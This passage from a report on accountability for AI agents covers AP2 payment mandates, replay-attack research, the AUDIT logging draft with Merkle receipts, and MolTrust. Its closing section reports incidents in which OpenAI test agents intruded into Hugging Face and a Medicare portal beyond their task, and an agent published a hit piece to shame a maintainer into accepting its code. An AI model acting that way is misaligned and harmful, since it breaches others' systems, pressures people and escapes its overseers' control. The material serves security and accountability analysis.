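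These fears are reasonable, because in the Comet dispute Amazon would have blocked the agent once it identified itself. The law could require agents that spend money to identify themselves, while forbidding dominant shops to refuse them merely because they compete with the shop's own agents. Regulators would then have to judge whether a shop's security concerns were genuine, which is difficult when, as with Muse, the shop and the developer disagree about how the agent handles passwords. Without a limit on refusals, even the developer of a well-behaved agent has a strong incentive to make it look like an ordinary browser.

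## The Agent Payments Protocol

A shop that admits a customer's agent still has to decide whether to accept its order. Purchases are a good test of accountability because any loss is financial and card companies already have rules about who bears it. But those rules were designed for a person clicking "buy" on a page they can see. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, replaces the click with signed statements of what the customer allowed.

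Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent makes while the customer is away. Google gives the example of buying scarce tickets the moment they go on sale. Google has also given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in. The alliance's payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will develop it.

### Roles and mandates

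AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. One company may fill several of them.

| Role | Lisbon example | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The assistant | Finds a room and builds the order |
| Merchant | The booking company | Signs an offer and checks that the agent may buy these items |
| Credential provider | The traveller's digital wallet | Checks that the agent may use her card and issues a payment token |
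| Merchant payment processor | The booking company's card processor | Checks that the token is for this order and takes the payment |
| Trusted surface | An approval screen on her phone | Shows her what she is authorising and obtains her consent |

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent, including the customer's own, as a potential attacker. The approval screen therefore must not use a language model, and ordinary code has to do the checking in every role.

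The agent carries two signed authorisations, called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. The payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the processor what the agent may pay. Either mandate can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorising one exact purchase.

### When the traveller is present

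Suppose the assistant buys the Lisbon stay directly from the booking company while the traveller watches. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The assistant puts a three-night stay for $1,150 in the basket, and the booking company signs an offer that lists the items and the price.
2. The assistant chooses one of her cards through the credential provider and drafts the two closed mandates.
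3. Her phone displays the details. She approves them with a fingerprint, for example, and the approval software signs both mandates.
4. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token for this purchase.
5. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the booking company, which compares the mandate with its offer and asks its processor to charge the card.
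6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this offer. The processor and the booking company then each issue a signed receipt.

A hash holds the documents together. Both mandates contain the same value:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(signed offer)

Someone who steals the payment mandate can't use it to pay for a different basket. Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it was issued for, so anyone who has all the documents can trace the charge back to the offer.

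The mandates protect a merchant only if it insists on them. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a companion standard for shopping messages, requires a merchant to refuse any order without a checkout mandate once both sides have announced support for AP2. AP2's designers acknowledge that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job when the customer is present. AP2 adds more when the customer is not there to check the basket.

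### When the traveller is away

If the traveller wants the agent to book a room when the price falls, she approves open mandates before she leaves. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants before she approves them. The mandates contain her limits and the agent's public key, so a thief would need the agent's secret key to use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows. AP2's sample mandates last one hour and allow the agent to buy one pair of sneakers from one shop for up to $200.

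When the assistant finds a suitable room, the booking company signs an offer as before. The assistant then signs the closed mandates with its own key and attaches the open ones. The booking company checks the items against her limits, and the credential provider checks the price. If either can't tell whether the order is within her limits, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the purchase herself.

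The assistant must show each party only the limits that party needs to check. The buyer's maximum price is in the payment mandate, which helps keep it from the seller. A seller that knew she would pay $1,200 could charge her that much. A seller that processes its own card payments might still see the maximum.

### A price limit and a changed basket

Suppose her mandates permit one three-night stay at either of two Lisbon hotels, bought from the booking company, for no more than $1,200. Four baskets would have these results:

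| Basket | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A stay at a permitted hotel | $1,150 | Everyone accepts it |
| The same stay after a price rise | $1,250 | The credential provider refuses because the price is over the limit |
| The stay plus an airport transfer | $1,190 | The booking company refuses because the mandate lists no transfer |
| The other permitted hotel, swapped in after the assistant signed | $1,150 | The booking company refuses because the new offer has a different hash |

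The transfer fails even though it fits the budget, because an order must contain every item on the customer's list and nothing else. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* illustrates the rule with a customer who wants socks and either red or blue shoes. An order for both pairs of shoes fails, and so does one without the socks. In the swapped-hotel case, the assistant could ask for a new offer and sign new mandates, since the traveller permitted that hotel too.

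The price limit is in whole cents, so $1,200 is written as 120000. But AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives 100.50 as an example value for the same field, which looks like dollars. A developer who confuses the two units could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

If the assistant in the original Lisbon story had bought the $1,900 package directly, the purchase would have failed on both price and contents. But the assistant passed the job to another company's agent, and the current version of AP2 does not cover the transfer of mandates between shopping agents. The Agent Identity Protocol addresses that handover, though it too needs a shared count to cap what several agents spend in total.

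### Replay and the wrong context

AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives a rejection of the previous attempt. This rule is a weak safeguard by itself because AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so another party has to record which authorisations the agent has already used.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, four eBay researchers (Lan, Kaul et al., 2026) studied this problem in the protocol's first version. They point out that agents retry failed requests, run tasks in parallel and leave copies of mandates in logs. A mandate could therefore authorise the same purchase twice before it expired, or authorise a purchase for a different task or merchant. The first version mentioned such risks but did not require merchants or processors to prevent them.

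Their fix has two parts. The signed mandate includes a fingerprint of its intended use:

context = H(task, agent, merchant, scope)

The verifier, a program placed in front of the merchant's system, recomputes this value from the actual request and rejects the request if the two values differ. Each mandate also carries a nonce, which the verifier accepts only once. Lan and colleagues tested four versions of the verifier with simulated agents and a mock merchant.

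| Checks made | Same purchase repeated | Mandate used for another task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Missed | Missed |
| With the context check | Missed | Stopped |
| With the single-use check | Stopped | Missed |
| With both | Stopped | Stopped |

The full version stopped every attack and rejected no valid requests. The rules roughly guarantee this result, since a program that stores used nonces will detect a repeat. The timing results are more informative. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.7 milliseconds, including 2.5 milliseconds for the signature check that any verifier needs.

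Lan and colleagues' memory estimate is too low. They expect a verifier that remembers nonces for 60 seconds to need several megabytes, but their ten-second test used about 12 MB for some 100,000 nonces. A full minute at that rate would produce about 600,000 nonces and use about 72 MB, which is still a small amount of memory for a company with so many customers.

Version 0.2 added defences against replay attacks. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, conclude that this version solves some earlier problems but its new features create others. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one of five ways to set up the protocol. They had to build their own test systems because no complete public deployment existed, so it remains unclear how real merchants and banks would handle these threats.

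Better replay checks don't stop prompt injection either. Aviv and colleagues point out that AP2's signatures don't cover the product descriptions and messages that led the agent to choose a purchase. Lan and colleagues likewise say that their verifier can't prevent agents from being manipulated.

### Visa, Mastercard and Proof

Other companies have proposed schemes that supply different evidence about a purchase.

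| Scheme | What it is meant to prove | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | That the order fits what the customer approved and matches the merchant's offer | Merchant, credential provider, card network, processor |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which shopping agent sent the request | Merchant |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | What the customer approved | Everyone involved in the payment |
| Proof's x401 | Who authorised the agent, and facts about that person | Any online service that asks |

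Visa identifies agents with HTTP message signatures, as Web Bot Auth does, but these signatures do not show whether the traveller wanted this room.

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google to work with AP2, comes closer to addressing that question. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) quotes Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, who describes it as a shared record of the user's intent that the whole payments industry can rely on. The record can show what the user approved, which may differ from what she intended.

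Proof, an identity company, designed x401 for services that need to know about the person behind an agent. A car-hire firm, for example, could use it to check that the traveller is old enough to drive. Biometric Update reports that Proof calls x401 the missing link, but Proof has a commercial interest in saying so because it supplies the first working implementation. x401 is easy to confuse with x402, a protocol for the payment itself. Coinbase created the foundation that now oversees x402 under the Linux Foundation, according to Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*.

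A merchant might want all of these, since identifying the agent doesn't establish the customer's age or budget. But supporting several schemes would be expensive for a small hotel, and PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are trying to make the protocols work together.

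### Signed evidence in a dispute

If the traveller finds a charge she doesn't recognise, an investigator with the full set of documents can recompute the hash of the offer, compare it with both mandates, and check that the receipts refer to those mandates. If the booking company signed an offer for $1,150 and charged $1,900, the signed offer contradicts the charge. If the assistant exceeded her limits, the open mandates show this, and also that the booking company or the credential provider failed to make a required check.

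The documents may be hard to assemble because the booking company and the assistant hold the checkout mandate, while the credential provider, card network and processor hold the payment mandate. A bank that receives the traveller's complaint may therefore know what she authorised the agent to pay but not what was in the basket. AP2's designers would like an automatic way to retrieve the missing mandate, but version 0.2 does not define one or state how long anyone must keep the records.

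The traveller's signature may not be hers either, because AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key after she approves a purchase on its screen. The mandate then proves only that the company reported her approval. If she later denies having approved anything, the main evidence against her comes from a company that might otherwise have to pay. A signature from a key on her own device would be more convincing, but it would still depend on the screen showing the purchase accurately. This problem is older than AI agents. As Blackburn and colleagues point out, a finance team can approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file its bank receives.

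Card rules already cover much of the fraud. According to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, if an agent authenticates properly and receives a valid token, liability generally follows the existing rules for such payments. The bank that issued the card carries the fraud risk, and the customer can still ask for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Worldpay processes payments for merchants and lobbies on their behalf, but the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson gives a similar account.

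### When the agent obeys the limits but misreads the wish

Suppose the traveller asks for a hotel in the centre of Lisbon. The assistant finds one called "Lisbon Centre", which is next to the airport, and puts it on her list. She sees the name and approves it. The assistant then books a non-refundable stay for $1,150. Every signature and hash is valid, and the payment is within the limits.

AP2 requires the agent to repeat her request back to her, but this might not help, because the name sounds right. The standard mandates record items, shops, prices and dates, but not the words she used to ask for them. Unless she or the assistant company keeps the conversation, nobody can prove that she wanted to be in the centre.

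Worldpay classes this kind of complaint as a dispute rather than fraud, and acknowledges that current rules don't make clear who bears the loss. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, argues that sellers are the most exposed. When a customer wins a chargeback, the seller loses the revenue and pays a fee, even if the agent caused the problem. Signed mandates could reduce that exposure. The booking company could show that the airport hotel it supplied was exactly what the traveller's mandate described, which would weaken her claim.

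The documentation presents AP2 as a source of evidence that can help card networks develop liability rules, so AP2 doesn't itself determine who bears this loss. There is a strong case for making the assistant company bear it, because the company made the mistake and can reduce such mistakes by having its assistant ask better questions. The main objection is that a traveller who had changed her mind could claim that the assistant misunderstood her. A signed copy of her original request would help distinguish the two cases, but would somewhat reduce her privacy.

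Existing law on delegation, which covers estate agents and other human representatives, is a starting point for AI agents. Under that law, evidence about a transaction is compared with the applicable laws and policies. According to Biometric Update, Rinearson thinks new regulation will also be necessary for people to trust AI agents in the long term.

### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol lets a seller and a buyer settle some of these questions in advance. It attaches the seller's published legal terms to a transaction and provides for a verifiable record of consent. A seller needs only an ordinary web server, with no blockchain or intermediary, and anyone may use the protocol under an open-source licence.

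AP2 lets merchants decide what to put in a signed offer. Its sample offer already includes a 30-day return policy, so the hash in the mandates covers that policy along with the price. If a booking company also included a hash of its full terms, it couldn't change them after the sale without detection.

Consent is harder to establish. The assistant might accept a clause that sends disputes to arbitration, and the traveller might learn only after a bad booking that she had given up her right to go to court. A record that the assistant accepted the terms does not prove that she authorised it to do so. The approval screen could display such clauses, but a customer who has delegated her shopping to save time may not read them.

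The protocol's supporters include Google, IBM, Wayfair and the digital-currency company Circle. Integra Ledger is in charge of the technology, and the founders plan to hand control to a neutral foundation. Biometric Update's account of the launch gives no figures for sellers using the protocol or disputes it has resolved. Backing from large companies is weak evidence of use. The association also has a reason to promote the idea, because it earns fees from arbitration.

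For the traveller's $700, a chargeback would probably be simpler than arbitration. The protocol could matter more when an agent pays in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, because no card issuer can reverse the payment.

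## The AUDIT proposal

Several companies hold the documents behind an AP2 payment, and a bank investigating a complaint may be unable to collect them. Tasks without a card payment often leave even fewer records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that every company handling a task keep records in a common form, so that an outsider can later put them together. The proposal, called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), is one attempt at the kind of audit trail Cerf wants, which would stand up in court.

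Kühlewind works for Ericsson and Birkholz for the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. In one of their examples, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. Each company may have logs, but she can't tell whose agent made the mistake, so she doesn't know whom to ask for a refund. AUDIT would help her find out afterwards, but using the same records to stop a bad purchase as it happens is outside its scope.

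### Four kinds of record

The September 2026 draft proposes four types of record:

- An interaction record contains what people and agents told each other, including prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
- An action record describes something an agent did to another system, at the point where it took effect.
- A delegation record names who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- An authorisation transition record notes a change in permissions, such as a user's approval of a larger purchase or the expiry of a grant.

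An investigator can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment by replaying the authorisation transition records in order. The interaction records keep the user's request, which the IETF draft on agent authentication does not include in its minimum list of what to log.

Every record also includes an "audit context" that links it to the others. The context contains a trace ID that stays the same for the whole task, a parent ID that points to the event that led to this one, and the identities of the agent that acted and the person it acted for. Agents pass the context along with each request, either in an access token or in a web request header, so no central system has to match up the records. Engineers already use similar IDs to trace requests through their own systems, but the existing format does not cover identity, delegation or permissions.

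A record can include an attestation (signed evidence of what software was running) or a reference to one stored elsewhere. If there is no attestation, the company can record that too, since its absence may matter to an investigator.

Kühlewind and Birkholz do not trust an agent to report on itself, so they want a separate auditing service to put the records into a standard form and sign them with its own key. They also want each outside service to describe the request it received, regardless of what the agent claims to have sent. They allow a cheaper arrangement in which each company stores its own agent's records and sends copies to the company its agent is dealing with. This requires more trust in the companies, though a company would find it hard to change a record without being noticed once the other company had a copy.

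### The Lisbon booking in three companies' records

The table shows the main records that the assistant company, the booking company and the hotel might have if they had all followed the draft. All the records would have the same trace ID.

| Record | Company | Type | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Assistant | Interaction | None | The traveller asks for three nights in Lisbon for no more than $1,200 |
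| A2 | Assistant | Authorisation transition | A1 | She approves one booking of up to $1,200 |
| A3 | Assistant | Delegation | A2 | The assistant lets the booking agent make one booking of up to $1,200 |
| B1 | Booking | Interaction | A3 | The booking agent receives a request for three nights at "around $1,200" |
| B2 | Booking | Action | B1 | The booking agent orders a package for $1,900 |
| H1 | Hotel | Action | B2 | The hotel receives the order and sells the package for $1,900 |

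An investigator could join them as follows:

1. She starts with H1, the sale, and reads its trace ID.
2. She asks all three companies for their records with that ID.
3. She follows the parent IDs back from H1 to the traveller's request in A1.
4. She checks the signatures and confirms that nobody has changed the records.
5. She works out which permission was in force when the booking agent placed its order. It was $1,200.
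6. She compares what each company sent with what the next one received.

The versions differ between A3 and B1. If A3 had contained no limit, the assistant company would be at fault. If B1 had contained the correct limit, that would mean the booking company's agent had ignored it. But each company's record supports its own account, so she needs more evidence to decide between them.

She may not get past step 2, because the draft gives neither the traveller nor an investigator a right to see the records. It describes an optional way for auditors to search them, but nobody has specified how that would work yet. The proposed working group's charter, which Birkholz (2026) sent to another IETF group for comment in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, explicitly leaves auditing policies to others. The booking company could therefore keep perfect records and refuse to show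 them to anyone without a court order.

### Merkle trees and receipts

The booking company could also rewrite B1 after hearing about the complaint. To guard against this, the auditing service registers important records with a transparency log, preferably one that somebody else runs, and receives a receipt. The draft takes this mechanism from SCITT, an IETF design for records about the origin of software and other products.

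The paired hashes in such a log typically form a Merkle tree. With eight records, the log's software does the following:

1. It hashes every record: h₁ = H(record 1), h₂ = H(record 2), and so on up to h₈.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair: h₁₋₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₋₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈.
3. It does the same with the results: h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₋₂, h₃₋₄) and h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₋₆, h₇₋₈).
4. It computes the root, H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈), and signs it.

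If B1 is the third record, its receipt needs only three hashes from the tree: h₄, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈. The investigator hashes the copy of B1 that the booking company gave her, which should produce h₃, and then computes

H(h₃, h₄) = h₃₋₄

H(h₁₋₂, h₃₋₄) = h₁₋₄

H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈) = root

and compares the result with the root that the log signed. If anyone has changed a single character of B1, the first hash comes out differently, and so does every hash above it.

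The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree. For a log of about a million records (2²⁰), that is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. A list of all the records' hashes would take about 34 megabytes. Each time the log doubles, the proof grows by 32 bytes.

A valid proof shows that the record existed when the log signed the root and that the investigator's copy is the same record. It does not show when the event took place. A company that sent its records to the log once a day would have up to a day to edit them first. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the company's systems, or as soon as the network allows.

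A dishonest operator of a single log could still show auditors inconsistent versions of its history after issuing a receipt, although the AUDIT draft says this is impossible. The operator could keep two trees, one with B1 and one without, and show them to different people. Each person's proof would check out. They would discover the fraud only if they compared roots, because two different signed roots for the same number of records prove that the operator cheated. The draft partly acknowledges this in its security section, which recommends that companies worried about a dishonest log register their records with several logs and check that they agree.

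### False records and missing records

A company can enter false information in its own log. If the booking agent received a firm limit of $1,200 and the booking company immediately recorded it as "around $1,200", the receipt would prove only that the company wrote "around $1,200" from the start. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on other companies' records to expose false entries, but in the Lisbon case the other company has just as much reason to lie.

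The two companies could avoid the problem by signing the same copy of the request before the booking agent starts work:

*s*₁ = Sign(*sk* of the assistant company, H(request))

*s*₂ = Sign(*sk* of the booking company, H(request))

Neither company could later produce a different version with both signatures, so A3 and B1 could not conflict in this way. But one company has to sign first, and the other might keep that signature and withhold its own. The assistant company can protect itself by treating the job as refused until it has both signatures.

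Missing records are harder to deal with than false ones, because a Merkle proof applies only to a record that someone has logged. The parent IDs reveal some missing records. If the booking company hid B2, the hotel's record would still name B2 as its parent, so the investigator would see the gap. But no other record names H1 as its parent, so the hotel could leave it out without breaking the chain.

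Joint records can expose more of these gaps if each company also numbers them. If the hotel has the booking company's record 57 and an airline has record 59, the investigator can demand record 58. The booking company could avoid this by keeping two sets of numbers, unless its partners compared the numbers they had received. If it secretly owned the hotel, it would control both signatures and could invent or omit any of their joint records.

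According to the draft, the proposal cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators in every role working together. In either case, a traveller would have to rely on evidence from outside the system, such as her bank statement.

### What courts ask for

A party presenting a record in court must first show that it is authentic, meaning that it is what the party claims it is. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support that finding. Since 2017, Rule 902 has also let a qualified person certify a copy of electronic data in writing, often by matching hashes, instead of testifying. Merkle proofs fit this procedure well. Someone must still explain who controlled the signing key and how the software created the record, because a judge can't determine either from a signature by "agent-42" alone.

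The chain of custody is the history of who held the evidence between its creation and the trial, and what they could have done to it. For a bloodstained shirt, this is recorded as signatures on a bag. For B1, it would cover the booking agent, the auditing service, the place where the company stored the record and every employee who could edit it. A log receipt makes the history after registration much less important, since any later change would show. The booking company would still need to document the hours or minutes before registration, and an attestation of the auditing service's software would help.

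A record that passes these tests is admitted as evidence, but the court can still decide not to believe it. Courts tend to give more weight to records that a business makes routinely at the time than to an account it writes after someone complains, which favours automatic records of the kind AUDIT proposes. AUDIT's interaction records may also include the reasoning that a language model writes down as it works. Courts should be more careful with this reasoning, because a model's stated reasons are not always what led to its choice.

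Few of these questions have settled answers for agents. Biometric Update concluded from the October 2026 identity conference that the industry has ideas about how to supply and trace evidence but has yet to work out what evidence to require and when. Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove pointed out at the conference that even a credit card is not strongly bound to an identity. Flawless records could therefore lead back to the traveller's card without showing whether she gave the order.

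### Privacy and cost

Records that let an investigator follow a task also let others follow it. If the whole delegation chain is sent with the order, the hotel learns about everyone earlier in the chain, including the traveller. Two services that receive the same trace ID can match their records. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that companies already use ordinary tracing data to build profiles of accounts, and that attackers use it to study their targets.

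The draft suggests several ways to reduce what leaks:

- The log can store a hash of a conversation, while the company keeps the text. The time of the entry still reveals that a conversation took place.
- Agents can encrypt the trace ID so that only certain auditors can read it, or use a different ID for each service.
- When a task leaves a company, an opaque code can replace the delegation chain, and only that company's records show what the code stands for.

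Each of these makes an investigation harder. An opaque code would hide the traveller's name from the hotel, but the investigator would depend on the assistant company to reveal it. A hash is little use if the company deletes the original text. Hashing also protects short messages poorly unless the company adds random data first, because anyone could hash guesses such as "under $1,000" and "under $1,100" until one matched.

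The draft contains no cost measurements, but its sample action record, which takes up about half a kilobyte, allows a rough estimate of storage. With a 640-byte proof for each, the six Lisbon records would need about 7 kilobytes, not counting signatures or long conversations. A million such bookings would need about 7 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Paying an independent auditing service and adapting every company's software to a common format would probably cost far more. The booking company would also be paying to produce evidence against itself, so it is unlikely to volunteer unless its customers or insurer insist or the law requires it.

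### The declined request

Kühlewind and Birkholz announced their first draft to an IETF mailing list on 19 May 2026, three days before the deadline to request a session at the July meeting. The IETF uses such sessions to find out whether a subject deserves a working group. Kühlewind's (2026) request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had a third backer, from Microsoft, and predicted an audience of 100. The IETF declined it on 6 July without giving a reason in the public history.

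Thomas Fossati of Linaro, a software engineering company, saw "quite a lot of overlap" with at least four existing groups, which he called both good and bad. Birkholz responded by sending the proposed charter to one of the four, the group that works on attestation. The request lists six overlapping groups, including those responsible for OAuth, WIMSE and Web Bot Auth, and identifies only a common format for the records as entirely new. The work therefore looks small enough for an existing group to take on, although the format has to cover conversations, permissions and actions together, and each existing group deals with only part of this.

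Sweeney (2026), an engineer building a product that lets agents use people's credentials, objected that the scope was too narrow. If an agent shops for someone on eBay and a dozen smaller sites, many of those sites will have no OAuth server and will recognise only a session cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a customer logged in. Sweeney asked for a form of receipt that works however the site handles logins. The objection is a good one, despite his commercial interest. Perplexity's Comet shops this way, inside the customer's own Amazon session, and the traveller is more likely to use an agent like that than one built for a large company.

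The IETF was willing to discuss agents, and its *BOF Requests* shows that by late June it had approved three other sessions about them, on how agents find one another, communicate and collaborate. In January it had turned down an earlier request for the collaboration session, so a refusal need not be final. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised draft in September. No working group has adopted it, and it expires on 11 March 2027.

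### The Recomputable Trust Protocol

A Zurich company called MolTrust already runs a system that produces similar evidence. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes it as a "recomputable trust protocol", meaning that outsiders can repeat its checks. AUDIT records what agents did, while MolTrust's main output is a signed verdict on whether an agent had permission to do it.

An agent's permissions are listed in a signed file, which might allow orders from one shop, cap the value of each transaction, limit the agent to 20 requests an hour and restrict it to the hours between 8 am and 8 pm. When the agent proposes an action, MolTrust's service checks it against the file, refuses anything the file does not allow and signs the result. If the Lisbon assistant's file had a limit of $1,200 and the agent proposed a $1,900 package, the service would refuse it, and anyone with the file and the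 proposal could confirm that the price was over the limit. The operator could still go ahead, but the traveller would then have strong evidence against the operator.

Repeating the calculation does not check its inputs. An agent that reported a price of $1,150 and then paid $1,900 would still get a valid approval. MolTrust therefore also keeps records signed by both sides of an interaction and puts the records' Merkle roots on a public blockchain. Some permission files also require the other party to have a minimum trust score, which MolTrust's own registry calculates.

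The system has been running since March 2026 and covers eight fields, including travel. Kroehl reports that its registry contains only dozens of agents and endorsements, and contrasts this with a single marketplace that claims 69,000 bots and 165 million transactions. The paper also gives a larger figure of 44,355 agents, but this comes from a tool that scans other systems, and it includes agents that never registered with MolTrust. The evidence shows that the software works on a small scale, but not how the system would cope with determined fraudsters. The paper lists an independent security audit as future work.

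Kroehl's more ambitious idea is meant for marketplaces and other closed groups that decide which agents to admit. When a marketplace turns someone away, that person usually can't tell whether the marketplace followed its published rules. A planned addition called the Combined Evidence Protocol would publish data about the organisations that rely on the system, and anyone could check whether five conditions hold at once.

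| Condition | Test network | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period, during which qualified members can object | 31 days | 31 days |
| Minimum number of qualified organisations | 11 | 101 |
| Minimum number of independent clusters | 3 | 4 |
| Largest share of votes for one organisation | 10% | 10% |
| Largest share for one cluster | At least 34% | 33% |

The clusters are meant to stop one person from posing as 101 organisations. The software compares who has endorsed each organisation and puts two of them in the same cluster if their endorsers overlap by more than 0.8. A common measure of overlap divides the number of endorsers they share by the total number that either has. Two organisations with ten endorsers each, nine of them shared, would score 9/11, or 0.82, and count as one cluster. With eight shared, they would score 8/12, or 0.67, and could count as two, so a fraudster who knew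 the threshold could try to stay just below it. Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested these thresholds under attack.

The network-wide part is not yet in force. It still needs a register of the organisations that rely on the system and a way to publish the data on several blockchains, and its target of 101 organisations is probably larger than MolTrust's whole registry today. The five conditions also do not match their stated purpose. One is a waiting period, and the other four concern how many independent organisations take part and how power is divided among them. None requires anyone to check an admission decision, so a marketplace could meet all five and still reject an agent that qualified under its own rules. To prove that, the agent's owner would need the rules, the application and a signed record of the refusal, and the marketplace would have to have kept them.

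## The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

The AUDIT proposal works only if companies agree to keep and share records. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got into other organisations' systems without following any identity protocol, and people had to work out afterwards whose agents they were.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 16 July, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had run the intrusion from start to finish.

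According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which let investigators rebuild the timeline and list the credentials involved. But the log did not show who was behind the attack. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company had not determined which model powered the attacking agents, or whether it was a hosted model or an open one that anybody could run.

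OpenAI gave its side in a technical report in August. Together with Hugging Face's announcement, it gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which nobody connects with Hugging Face |
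| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and warns Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |

When OpenAI called about the credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI machine and an account on a third company's service that OpenAI had just traced to its agents. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) picks this call as his favourite detail because OpenAI learned that it was the attacker while trying to help the victim.

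Attribution therefore took seven days from the end of the attack and four from the announcement. Accounts differ on who deserves credit for it. OpenAI (2026) stated on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California's attorney general, who later sued, asserts that by OpenAI's own account the company learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control. According to OpenAI's August timeline, its own alert started the investigation, but it needed Hugging Face's findings to confirm what the agents had done.

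### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data, and the portal's operators did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

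OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of old test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. On 15 September, Services Australia confirmed the weakness OpenAI had described. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

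OpenAI told the agency about the access 83 days after it happened, or 84 counting from the American date. It took up to 54 days to find the incident and about 29 more to report it. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He had flown in from the United States after Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

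By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its review of its old records covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than US$500,000 a day, which a small operator could not afford.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Australian politicians could at least question OpenAI, but nobody knew who owned the agent that Scott Shambaugh had to deal with in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib. Willison (2026) describes how the agent used an account on GitHub, a site where developers share software, to offer a small improvement to the library's code. After Shambaugh turned it down, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In his own account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to shame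 him into accepting the code.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment", said that he had neither commissioned nor read the post before it appeared, and apologised. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents, and had its own accounts.

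The operator had also switched between models from several providers. According to a copy of a later post by Shambaugh on Longterm Wiki, this meant that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why he left the agent running for six days after the attack.

| Incident | Who noticed the harm | How the operator became known |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim, within days | The two companies compared evidence, seven days after the attack ended |
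| Medicare | Nobody, until OpenAI reviewed its records | OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the access |
| Shambaugh | The victim | The operator confessed, but stayed anonymous |

### What could have shortened the search

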